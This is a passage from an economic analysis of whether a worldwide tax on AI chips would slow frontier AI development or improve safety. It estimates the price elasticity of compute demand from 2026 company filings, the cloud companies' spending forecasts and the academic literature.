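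The model leaves out some of the effects that could move the elasticity furthest from 1. Developers cannot enter or leave the race, and the size of the prize does not depend on how good their systems are. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims only by solving the model at many combinations of values, and did not prove them.

They also study discounts on compute, which are relevant to companies that would pay less of a chip tax. A very large discount for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, since that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. A small discount can make things worse, because competitors cut corners to keep up. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that price changes alone do not look especially promising for improving safety. Taxes or subsidies that depend on what a developer does, such as a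 discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better. A tax could still delay training without improving safety.

### Revenue and commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. Even at the slower rate, revenue would grow by 60 percent in a little under four months. A 100 percent chip tax would raise the cost of compute by about 60 percent at most, so Anthropic could soon afford as much compute as it was buying before the tax. But without the tax it would have grown just as much and could have spent the money on more compute, so fast growth shortens the delay without making demand less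 elastic.

Revenue also depends on compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. A developer in that position loses sales when it gets fewer chips, which leaves less money for next year's compute unless it can raise its prices. Raising prices might be hard, since price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A tax on every developer would at least put the same pressure on competitors' costs.

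In the short run, chips can be so scarce that an extra one is worth much more to a developer than it costs, so the developer will still want it at a higher price. Anthropic's third quarter fits that description. It bought short-term compute that, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute, although $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations exceeded the loss. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

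This is the best evidence in Anthropic's accounts for an elasticity below 1, but it isn't strong. Use of Anthropic's models was growing quickly, so the company would have bought more compute at the old price too, and we can't tell from the accounts how much more. The premium also applied to only part of its compute, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. A company willing to pay extra for some compute during a shortage might not pay extra for all of it for years.

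Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. In the contest model with four rivals, spending $895 billion would make sense only for a prize of about $4.8 trillion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic will make the payments over many years and much of the compute will serve customers.

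Commitments this large don't by themselves show that Anthropic would keep buying at any price, because its response to a tax depends on the contracts. If a contract covers a certain amount of capacity at a set price, Anthropic is a fixed-quantity buyer until it expires, and the supplier bears the tax unless the contract lets it charge more. If Anthropic has promised to spend a certain sum at market rates, it is a fixed-budget buyer, and a tax reduces what that sum buys. We can't tell from a dollar total how much of the spending falls under each kind of contract.

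Anthropic can't cover the commitments from the money it has. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. According to Anthropic (2026), its initial public offering in November raised $91.6 billion for the company, and a private share sale raised another $26 billion, before fees. These sums total $264 billion, less than a third of the commitments. The rest has to come from future revenue or more outside capital. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of the lab's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Such spending depends on what investors and managers expect AI to earn later.

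The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. These companies sell chips, memory or cloud computing, so Anthropic's suppliers are helping to pay for its purchases. If those suppliers accepted lower margins to absorb a chip tax, they would have less to invest in their customers. The tax could then reduce developers' budgets even if it hardly changed the price of a chip.

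OpenAI has raised less in its latest round, but at a high valuation. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covers the first part of the round, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the total at $15 billion by 12 November. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. At $1.25 trillion, it could raise another $50 billion by selling about 4 percent of the company, if it found enough buyers at that price. OpenAI may therefore be able to raise much more money, and a chip tax need not force it to keep its budget fixed. In the basic contest, however, a larger budget would not be worth the cost to its shareholders.

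### The cloud companies' cash

Developers rent much of their compute from large cloud companies, which have made purchase commitments of their own. These are contracts to buy servers, power or buildings later, and they stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, reported in August that Google's commitments alone came to $811 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon count these contracts differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). The totals still suggest that much of the hardware due in the next year or so would arrive even if a tax made it more expensive.

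Paying for compute is already a strain. In the third quarter, free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion, and it had spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. The four companies' combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion.

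*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending that quarter at more than $210 billion. If a tax raised that bill by 15 percent and they bought the same equipment, they would need about $31 billion more a quarter, and their shortfall would more than double. All four are very profitable and have good access to credit, so they could find the money for a while, but they would have to borrow more, sell shares, or cut dividends and other investments.

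Even without a chip tax, the cloud companies no longer pay for all their AI investment from current income. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Meta is selling $35 billion of stock as part of a $60 billion plan. Yicai cites a forecast by the credit rating agency S&P Global that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and may not recover until 2029. Companies pay for data centres long before they collect the income, so negative cash flow does not mean that the investments are failing. Cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google over the year. But the cloud companies' future purchases now depend more on what shareholders and lenders will accept.

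### The autumn fall in AI shares

Shareholders became much less accepting of AI spending in the autumn. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5 percent and the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell by 17.9 percent, according to a chart in Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Alphabet's shares lost 12.6 percent, their worst day since the company went public, after it reported negative cash flow and weak advertising revenue. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft, which had been havens in earlier AI sell-offs, were falling too. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 lost more than 4 percent on 25 November. Nvidia fell another 7.4 percent on 4 December, while investors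 questioned whether AI companies' revenue could cover their infrastructure commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

Frontier developers could still raise money during the sell-off. Anthropic went public in the middle of it, and its shares sold above the expected price range (Katz, 2026, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*). They fell on their second day of trading. On 25 November they rose while infrastructure shares kept falling (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Investors may be distinguishing between companies that sell compute and companies that use it, though a few days of trading can't establish that.

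A company whose share price has halved must sell twice as large a stake to raise the same sum. If share prices stay low, developers and cloud companies are more likely to reach the limit of what they can raise, and a company at its limit cannot spend more when compute becomes more expensive. If a tax were introduced in those conditions, the elasticity would probably be at least 1. In a boom, when companies have contracts to fulfil and investors are eager to buy shares, the elasticity could be well below 1 for a year or two.

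A tax could also lower the limit itself, but the effect would vary among borrowers. In the contest model, taxing every developer leaves each one's expected profit unchanged, so its investors have no reason to leave. Companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them out are more exposed, as CCIA assumed in its tariff estimate. If those companies scaled back their plans, developers that rent from them would lose capacity even if the developers' own investors stayed.

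A lasting slump would slow the growth of compute and delay some training runs even without the tax. But any cut in purchases caused by the tax would delay runs longer than the same cut would in a boom, because compute would be growing more slowly.

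## How AI companies responded to dearer compute in 2026

No frontier developer has paid a chip tax, but in 2026 compute became more expensive for all of them at once. Memory prices multiplied, AI chip rents rose when most people in the market had expected them to fall, and the largest buyers told investors how this was affecting their budgets. This is the closest thing so far to a test of a worldwide chip tax. The companies seem to have paid more and kept buying, which would suggest that a tax causes little delay, but the same figures are also consistent with a large response to price.

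### How much prices rose

Memory prices rose the most. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that contract prices for DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, went up about 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and expected another 58 to 63 percent in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Together those increases would triple the price in six months. TrendForce forecast a smaller rise for the third quarter, of 13 to 18 percent for server memory, and expects prices to keep climbing through the second half of 2027, according to *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the computing marketplace Akash. The guide attributes part of the shortage to the high-bandwidth memory inside accelerators, which takes up about four times as much silicon wafer as ordinary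 DRAM of the same capacity and so leaves factories less room to make other memory.

The cost of renting AI chips also rose. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing capacity each month. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the price of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. By August the median on-demand price of an H100 was $3.38 an hour. On-demand prices are usually higher than contract prices, so this figure doesn't show how much contract prices rose after March.

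In August, Bloomberg and The Information reported that Nvidia servers with Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips would cost 15 to 17 percent more from early 2027 because of memory costs. The Information estimated that this would add at least $5 billion to the hardware bill of a one-gigawatt data centre. Morgan Stanley estimates that a full rack of Vera Rubin chips costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for its predecessor. The new rack also does more computing, so the price of compute has risen by much less than the price of a rack.

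The best figure for how much costs rose for a large buyer comes from Microsoft. On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) forecast roughly $190 billion of capital spending for the calendar year and attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices. The same equipment and buildings would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so the increase was about 15 percent. A 25 percent chip tax would raise the cost of compute by about as much if sellers passed all of it on.

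### What the four largest buyers did

Meta (2026) also raised its forecast in April, by $10 billion at both ends of the range. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to extra data centre costs for future years. Alphabet added $5 billion, but its finance chief spoke of "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources", as Gerut reports. Amazon kept its forecast unchanged until July.

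The table gives each company's forecast for 2026 in billions of dollars. Most of the figures for January, July and October come from Fitzgerald, whose January number for Microsoft is an estimate.

| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
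| Microsoft | 140 or more | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 630–660 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The totals mix several definitions of capital spending. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease (a long lease that accountants treat much like a purchase) on the day the lease begins. Meta counts the principal only as it repays the lease, according to its July results (Meta, 2026). Amazon forecasts cash spending. Following one company through the year is safer than comparing two, but Microsoft changed what its figure covers halfway through the year.

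### Why Microsoft's forecast fell

Microsoft's capital spending forecast fell by $20 billion between April and October, mostly because of an accounting change. In July, Microsoft extended the expected useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 (Microsoft, 2026). Whether a lease counts as a finance lease depends partly on how much of the building's life it covers. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which its capital spending figure excludes. This change lowered the forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion. Microsoft said its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged.

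The last $5 billion was postponed spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors on the October earnings call that some of the delayed outside capacity would now arrive in the first half of 2027. Adding the delayed leases back would bring the October forecast to about $185 billion. Some of the postponed spending may never happen, since Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

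The fall from $190 billion to $170 billion came entirely from a lease rule and some late deliveries, neither of which was a response to price. An analyst who attributed the whole fall to the 15 percent price rise would wrongly estimate an elasticity of about 0.8.

### The elasticity Microsoft's figures seem to imply

Microsoft's April forecast appears to suggest the opposite. It can be read as a plan to spend $165 billion, plus $25 billion to cover higher prices for the same purchases. On that reading, Microsoft buys a fixed quantity even when prices rise.

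But the $25 billion is only the difference between what the equipment costs now and what the same equipment would have cost before. It doesn't measure how much equipment Microsoft would have bought at the old prices. If Microsoft had always meant to spend $190 billion and refused to go higher, it would have bought 13 percent less equipment than it intended, and it would still have been correct to tell investors that $25 billion of its spending came from higher prices.

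To calculate the elasticity we would need to know P, the amount in billions of dollars that Microsoft would have spent in 2026 if prices had not risen:

e = ln(P ÷ 165) ÷ ln(190 ÷ 165)

| P, spending if prices had not risen | Implied elasticity |
|---|---:|
| $140 billion (the January estimate) | −1.2 |
| $152 billion (analysts' average forecast before the April call) | −0.6 |
| $165 billion | 0 |
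| $177 billion | 0.5 |
| $190 billion | 1 |
| $204 billion | 1.5 |

The first two rows would mean that Microsoft bought more because prices went up, which makes no sense. More likely, it wanted more equipment than outsiders had expected, whatever the price. Analysts who follow Microsoft were $38 billion short of its April forecast, which is more than the $25 billion between a fixed-quantity buyer and a fixed-budget buyer in this table. Even Microsoft may have no reliable value for P, because its managers already know current prices when they make their plans.

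Meta's spending forecasts are better evidence, because Meta published one before it raised its budget to cover higher component prices and another afterwards. The midpoint of the forecast rose 8 percent, from $125 billion to $135 billion. If higher prices explain nearly all of that increase, Meta kept its 2026 purchases about the same and paid more for them. This is the strongest sign from 2026 that a large buyer's elasticity can be well below 1 for some months.

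It may not stay there for years. A company with a half-finished data centre has already paid for land, power and construction, and it gets nothing for that money until the servers arrive. It will pay much more for this year's servers rather than leave the building empty, but it can still start fewer buildings next year. There are also two reasons to doubt the 8 percent. Memory was already getting more expensive when Meta made its January forecast, so the forecast may have allowed for some of the rise. Meta also had some reason to stress the part of the increase it couldn't control, since a bigger budget could worry investors, and its shares fell by 6 percent when it raised the budget in April.

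Amazon, by contrast, kept its budget at $200 billion in April while memory prices were soaring, which looked like the behavior of a buyer with a fixed budget, but then raised it by 10 percent in July. With Microsoft's leases added back, the midpoints of all four companies' forecasts rose from a total of about $645 billion in January to $745 billion in October. This increase of roughly 15 percent is about the same as the rise in Microsoft's costs, so the group seems to have bought the quantity it planned in January. This doesn't prove an elasticity of 0, because the companies' need for compute was growing all year.

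### When demand raises the price

Compute prices rose in 2026 in large part because demand grew, whereas a chip tax would raise prices without increasing demand. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand for chips to image and video generation, AI agents that work through long tasks, and AI developers with new capital to spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in a single quarter.

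Rents on old H100s rose because more customers were competing for the same machines. Their owners had bought them years earlier, and more expensive memory does not raise the cost of running an installed chip. Higher costs did contribute indirectly, because server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Some cloud operators then slowed or abandoned new deployments, which left less capacity to rent.

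This mixture of causes makes a simple calculation misleading. Let e be the elasticity of demand, as before, and let s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers deliver more for each one percent rise in price. Let w be the share of the price rise that comes from growing demand, with the rest coming from higher costs. If we divide the percentage fall in quantity by the percentage rise in price, we get

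apparent elasticity = (1 − w) × e − w × s

When the price rises without a shift in demand, as it would under a tax, w is 0 and the calculation gives the true elasticity. When growing demand explains the whole price rise, w is 1 and the calculation gives −s, which measures how readily factories expand, not how buyers respond to price.

Suppose that buyers have fixed budgets (so e is 1), that s is also 1, and that demand and costs each cause half the price rise. The apparent elasticity is then 0. For example, buyers might want 15 percent more compute at any given price while sellers offer 13 percent less. The price would rise by 15 percent and the quantity wouldn't change. These buyers would seem to ignore the price, even though a tax that doubled it would halve their purchases.

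Other combinations of w and s also give an apparent elasticity of 0. If demand caused two thirds of the price rise and s were 0.5, fixed-budget buyers would again look like fixed-quantity buyers. If demand caused none of the rise, an apparent elasticity of 0 would be real. We would need both w and s to tell these cases apart, and we can't work them out from a single year's price and quantity. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres now take 70 percent of the world's memory output, so w is unlikely to be small.

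This also weakens some of the commentary from the spring. Gerut quotes an S&P Global analyst, Melissa Otto, who took the higher budgets as a sign that companies are willing to pay more for components. They clearly were, but compute was also worth more to them than a year earlier. SemiAnalysis goes further and calls demand relatively inelastic for now. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But that is an average return, and how much customers cut back depends on the uses that are barely worth their cost. There could be many of these even if the average is high. SemiAnalysis also helps clients find GPUs to rent, and it relies partly on its own experience as an enthusiastic user.

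### Contracts signed before the price rise

Much of the hardware that arrived in 2026 was on order before prices jumped. Narahari cites a market analysis by Thunder Compute, which found that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon placed large orders for Blackwell chips in 2025 that tied up most of Nvidia's supply through 2026 and into 2027. Spending in 2026 therefore partly reflects decisions made at 2025 prices. If higher prices led these companies to order less, some of the drop would not show up in deliveries until 2027 or 2028.

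The rental index tracks one-year contracts, which SemiAnalysis considers the most sensitive measure of the market because they attract customers outside the big AI labs and overflow demand from large buyers. The labs lock in most of their large clusters for four or five years. Some customers also renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before. The average price that frontier developers paid must therefore have risen by less than the index's 38 percent, which is the increase a new customer would have faced.

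Some contracts will keep companies' spending steady long after the price of compute changes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses them, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). It will owe that minimum even if the market price of compute doubles or halves next year. New commitments are also hard to interpret. Google's had grown from $811 billion to $924 billion by the end of September, but such a total can grow because equipment has become more expensive or because the company has ordered more of it.

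Contracts don't fully explain the companies' response, because the largest buyers say they have room to change course. During questions on the July call, Microsoft's finance chief said that processors have fairly short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened, and that it could also change the timing of its construction. Microsoft could probably have cut back somewhat when prices rose, but chose not to. Its customers wanted more than it could supply, so we can't infer from this choice how it would respond to a tax when demand is weaker.

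An analyst also asked how Microsoft was coping with the price of components. Hood said the company was getting more work out of existing machines and writing higher prices into new customer contracts. Capital spending figures don't capture the first method. Microsoft raised the amount of Copilot work its hardware could handle by more than 50 percent in the third quarter alone, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and used such gains to make up for capacity that arrived late. Microsoft would have wanted much of this improvement at any price, but expensive hardware makes the engineering effort more worthwhile. A company can therefore respond to higher prices while its chip purchases hardly change.

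### Shortages and price responses

Some companies did go without compute in 2026. In April, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". Tunguz, who quotes the remark from the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI cancelled products for this reason. Friar was describing a shortage, in which a company would pay the going rate but can't find a seller. A tax is meant to produce a different kind of cutback, in which a company could buy more compute at the going rate but decides it isn't worth the money.

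Compute was scarce in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three. Demand still exceeded supply at Microsoft in October.

Physical bottlenecks held back purchases that buyers intended to make. Tom's Hardware reports that TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20 percent to 13 percent, because small chips that manage power and monitor the server were taking 35 to 40 weeks to arrive. Large electrical transformers took about 128 weeks. If we attributed the slower growth in shipments to higher prices, we might wrongly conclude that buyers had chosen to buy less.

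We can learn little from this kind of rationing about how strongly demand for compute responds to price. We know only that the compute a company couldn't get was worth at least the market price to it, and perhaps far more. A tax would fall largely on sellers while the shortage lasted. Once supply caught up, a developer in OpenAI's position could buy as much as it wanted at the taxed price, but we can't tell from 2026 how much that would be.

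The clearest response to price came from cloud operators that slowed or dropped deployments when servers became too expensive to earn a good return. Nobody has published a count of these operators or an estimate of the capacity they gave up. They do not train frontier models, although they may rent servers to companies that do. Their cutbacks raised rental prices, which made the remaining projects more profitable and drew operators back. A chip tax could have the same effect, with smaller operators cutting first and rental prices rising until new capacity paid for itself again.

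Nvidia's price rise for 2027 will provide another year of evidence, but demand for AI probably caused this rise too. Large customers have known about it since August, yet in October Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft still told investors to expect higher spending. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest buyers could spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027, about 37 percent more than in 2026. That would cover a 17 percent rise in server prices and still buy considerably more equipment. They might have bought even more without the price rise, but measuring that difference would require a price change that demand for AI did not cause.

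## Measured price elasticities of computing demand

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how frontier developers' purchases of compute respond to its price. Developers don't publish most records of what they bought and what they paid. The price rises of 2026 came largely from growing demand, which makes the effect of price on purchases hard to isolate.

Researchers who need an elasticity have had to assume one, and their assumptions differ. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses values between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing, in line with studies of internet services. The researchers reason that electricity and compute make up a small share of the value of AI services. That may be true of a bank that uses a chatbot, but compute is one of a frontier developer's largest costs. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), which covers blockchains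 whose computations double as AI inference, assumes an elasticity above 1.

The measurements that do exist concern other buyers, other products or only part of a developer's decision.

### Research compute at four AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come closest to the right buyers. They assembled yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, to find out how readily a lab swaps researchers for compute. Their equation is

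ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a lab's compute per employee rises when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu first estimate σ at 2.58, which would mean that labs can easily substitute between compute and employees. Because larger models call for larger experiments, they then add the size of each lab's training runs to the equation, and the estimate drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

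The second result depends heavily on an assumption about missing data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each lab used for research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result is weak because compute became much cheaper while the labs were growing for many other reasons, and 27 observations aren't enough to separate the effect of price from the others.

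Even a reliable σ would settle less than one might expect. Under the standard formula for a producer with constant returns to scale,

e = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

where s is the share of compute in the cost of research and η is the percentage by which a lab cuts its research when research becomes one percent more expensive. Suppose that s is 80 percent and η is 1. Then e is 0.8 if σ is 0, and about 1.3 if σ is 2.58. A lab that spends most of its money on compute has little else to switch to, so e depends mainly on how much research it still wants at the higher cost, which nobody has measured.

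### Demand for language-model services

Developers also buy compute to serve customers, and there are better data on how those customers respond to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open-source model there at different prices, so the paper uses 32,539 daily observations to compare how much customers used the same model from each provider.

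In data from one marketplace for AI models, a provider whose price is 1 percent higher sells an estimated 1.11 percent fewer tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the data are consistent with an elasticity from about 0.7 to 1.5. Without controls for differences between models, the estimate is only 0.55, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, also reports an elasticity of almost exactly 1, but it uses data from the same marketplace, so it is not much of an independent check.

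An elasticity of 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole. A customer who leaves one provider usually goes to another that runs the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. If a worldwide tax raised every provider's costs, customers would have no untaxed provider to switch to. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the short-run elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller than their estimate. They also think the long-run response could be larger, since companies take time to decide how much to use language models.

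Price cuts in the summer of 2026 produced much higher elasticities. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, two new OpenAI models, Luna and Terra, sold at up to 90 and 60 percent off, respectively, between 27 July and 14 August. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, which would imply elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9. Use of Sol, a third model that OpenAI launched the same day but kept at list price, rose only 11 percent, so the discounts probably caused most of the jump.

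But a discount on two models is very different from a price change for all of AI. Roughly three quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models, and some of the new customers may previously have bought from OpenAI directly. In the six days after OpenRouter's half-price offer ended, use was 38 percent higher than during the offer. Customers who have built a model into their software may not leave at once when its price goes up, so a price rise can have a smaller immediate effect than an equal price cut.

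The elasticity of demand for tokens also differs from the elasticity of demand for compute. Suppose that compute accounts for half the price of a token and that the elasticity of demand for tokens is 0.8. A 10 percent rise in the cost of compute would then raise token prices by 5 percent and reduce token use by about 4 percent, so the elasticity of demand for inference compute would be only 0.4. Developers might reduce their compute use further by serving customers with smaller models or more efficient software. Neither elasticity measures how developers would change their training.

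### Business computers in the 1990s

The best long-run evidence comes from *Explaining the Investment Boom of the 1990s* (Tevlin and Whelan, 2000), which studied American businesses' stock of computers from 1980 to 1997. It related the stock's growth to economic output and to the cost of capital, which combines the purchase price with interest, depreciation and taxes. In the long run, a 1 percent rise in the cost of capital reduced the stock of computers by 1.6 percent, and a 1 percent rise in the purchase price alone reduced it by 1.83 percent. For all business equipment together, a 1 percent rise in the cost of capital reduced the stock by only 0.18 percent.

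Tevlin and Whelan explain much of the difference by how long companies expect a change in cost to last. Adjusting the amount of equipment is slow and expensive, so a company responds less to a cost change that may soon reverse. Computers became cheaper through technical progress, which nobody expected to be undone, whereas changes in interest rates and tax rules tend to be temporary. In their model, companies respond about half as much to these temporary changes as to changes in purchase prices. A chip tax that buyers believed permanent would therefore reduce the stock of chips more than one they expected the next government to repeal.

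The estimate of 1.83 could be too low or too high. Statisticians have to adjust computer prices for rapidly improving quality, and Tevlin and Whelan show that errors in this adjustment push the estimate towards 1. If such errors occurred, the true elasticity is above 1.83. Computers also became more useful in the 1990s as businesses connected them to the internet. Allowing for a steady trend in usefulness made little difference to the results, but a sudden increase could still have made buyers look more responsive to price than they were.

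A frontier developer probably responds less to price than those businesses did. Tevlin and Whelan suggest that the figure is high because computers easily replaced other inputs. A company that found computers too expensive could keep using clerks and paper, but a developer that wants to train a larger model has no comparable alternative. The Tevlin and Whelan estimate is therefore more useful as an upper end for the long run than as a central value.

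### Tax changes and large companies

The buyers of AI chips include some of the world's largest companies, so it matters whether large companies respond less to taxes. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, examined more than 120,000 American firms during two periods when Congress let them deduct more of the cost of new equipment in the year they bought it. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, which gained more from the change, with industries that gained less. The policy raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded 95 percent more strongly than big ones.

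Zwick and Mahon's elasticities, such as 2.27 for the largest firms, aren't directly comparable with the others in this section because they measure the response to the present value of a dollar of tax deductions, not to the price of equipment. At a 35 percent tax rate, a 1 percent fall in the after-tax price of a computer corresponds to a rise of about 0.02 in that present value. The largest firms would therefore buy about 4.5 percent more equipment for each 1 percent fall in price. A survey that Zwick and Mahon cite reports that earlier research put the elasticity with respect to the cost of capital between 0.5 and 1.

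The number is so high partly because it measures a year's purchases, not the total stock. A company that normally buys a fifth of its stock each year has to buy 5 percent more to end the year with 1 percent more equipment. Firms also gave immediate cash much more weight than a present-value calculation would. On a $1 million purchase of computers, the policy cut the first year's tax bill by $140,000, although the present value of getting the deductions earlier was only about $20,000.

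Cash seems to matter at least as much as size. Firms with little cash for their size responded about 2.6 times as strongly as firms with plenty. The big cloud companies used to be among the most cash-rich businesses, but three of the four spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, so they may now be more sensitive to cost than their size suggests.

Firms that were making losses didn't respond at all, since they had no current tax bill to reduce. A loss-making AI developer could still respond to a chip tax, because an excise is due on every chip whether or not the buyer makes a profit, and so costs the developer cash immediately.

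*Heterogeneous Responses to Corporate Marginal Tax Rates* (Eskandari and Zamanian, 2019) finds that among American manufacturers, investment responds more to cuts in the marginal tax rate at large firms than at small ones. The evidence on size is too mixed to justify lowering e for AI companies just because they are big.

### The elasticity implied by Nvidia's margin

Nvidia has good reason to know how its customers respond to price, and its profit margin may reveal some of what it knows. Suppose it raises its price by 1 percent. It earns 1 percent more on its sales, but it sells e percent fewer chips, and on each lost sale it gives up its gross margin, m. At the most profitable price, the gain equals the loss:

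1 = e × m

so e = 1 ÷ m. A margin of 75 percent implies an elasticity of about 1.33. It can't be below 1 at the most profitable price, because Nvidia could then charge more, make fewer chips and still take in more money.

The elasticity of 1.33 is for Nvidia's chips alone. If Nvidia raised its price, some of the customers it lost would buy from AMD or Google instead, but a tax on every chip wouldn't send them to a competitor. If Nvidia supplied 70 percent of the market and its rivals couldn't produce more, the elasticity for all AI chips would be 0.7 × 1.33, or about 0.93. But if chips make up 60 percent of the cost of compute, and buyers need everything else in fixed proportion, a 1 percent rise in chip prices makes compute only 0.6 percent more expensive, so an elasticity of 0.93 for chips corresponds to about 1.6 for compute.

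The calculation assumes that Nvidia sets its price to maximise current profit and can supply as many chips as it can sell at that price. If chips are scarce and Nvidia charges the highest price at which they all sell, it would earn more by cutting the price and selling more chips if it had them, so e is above 1.33. If it has enough chips but charges less than the most profitable price, perhaps to discourage customers from designing their own, e is below 1.33. If chips are both scarce and underpriced, as they may have been in 2026, the margin is very weak evidence about e.

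Chips also last for years, which gives customers a reason to wait for a lower price. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If a chip is worth y to an eager buyer and x to a less eager one, the most the seller can charge at first is

d × x + (1 − d) × y

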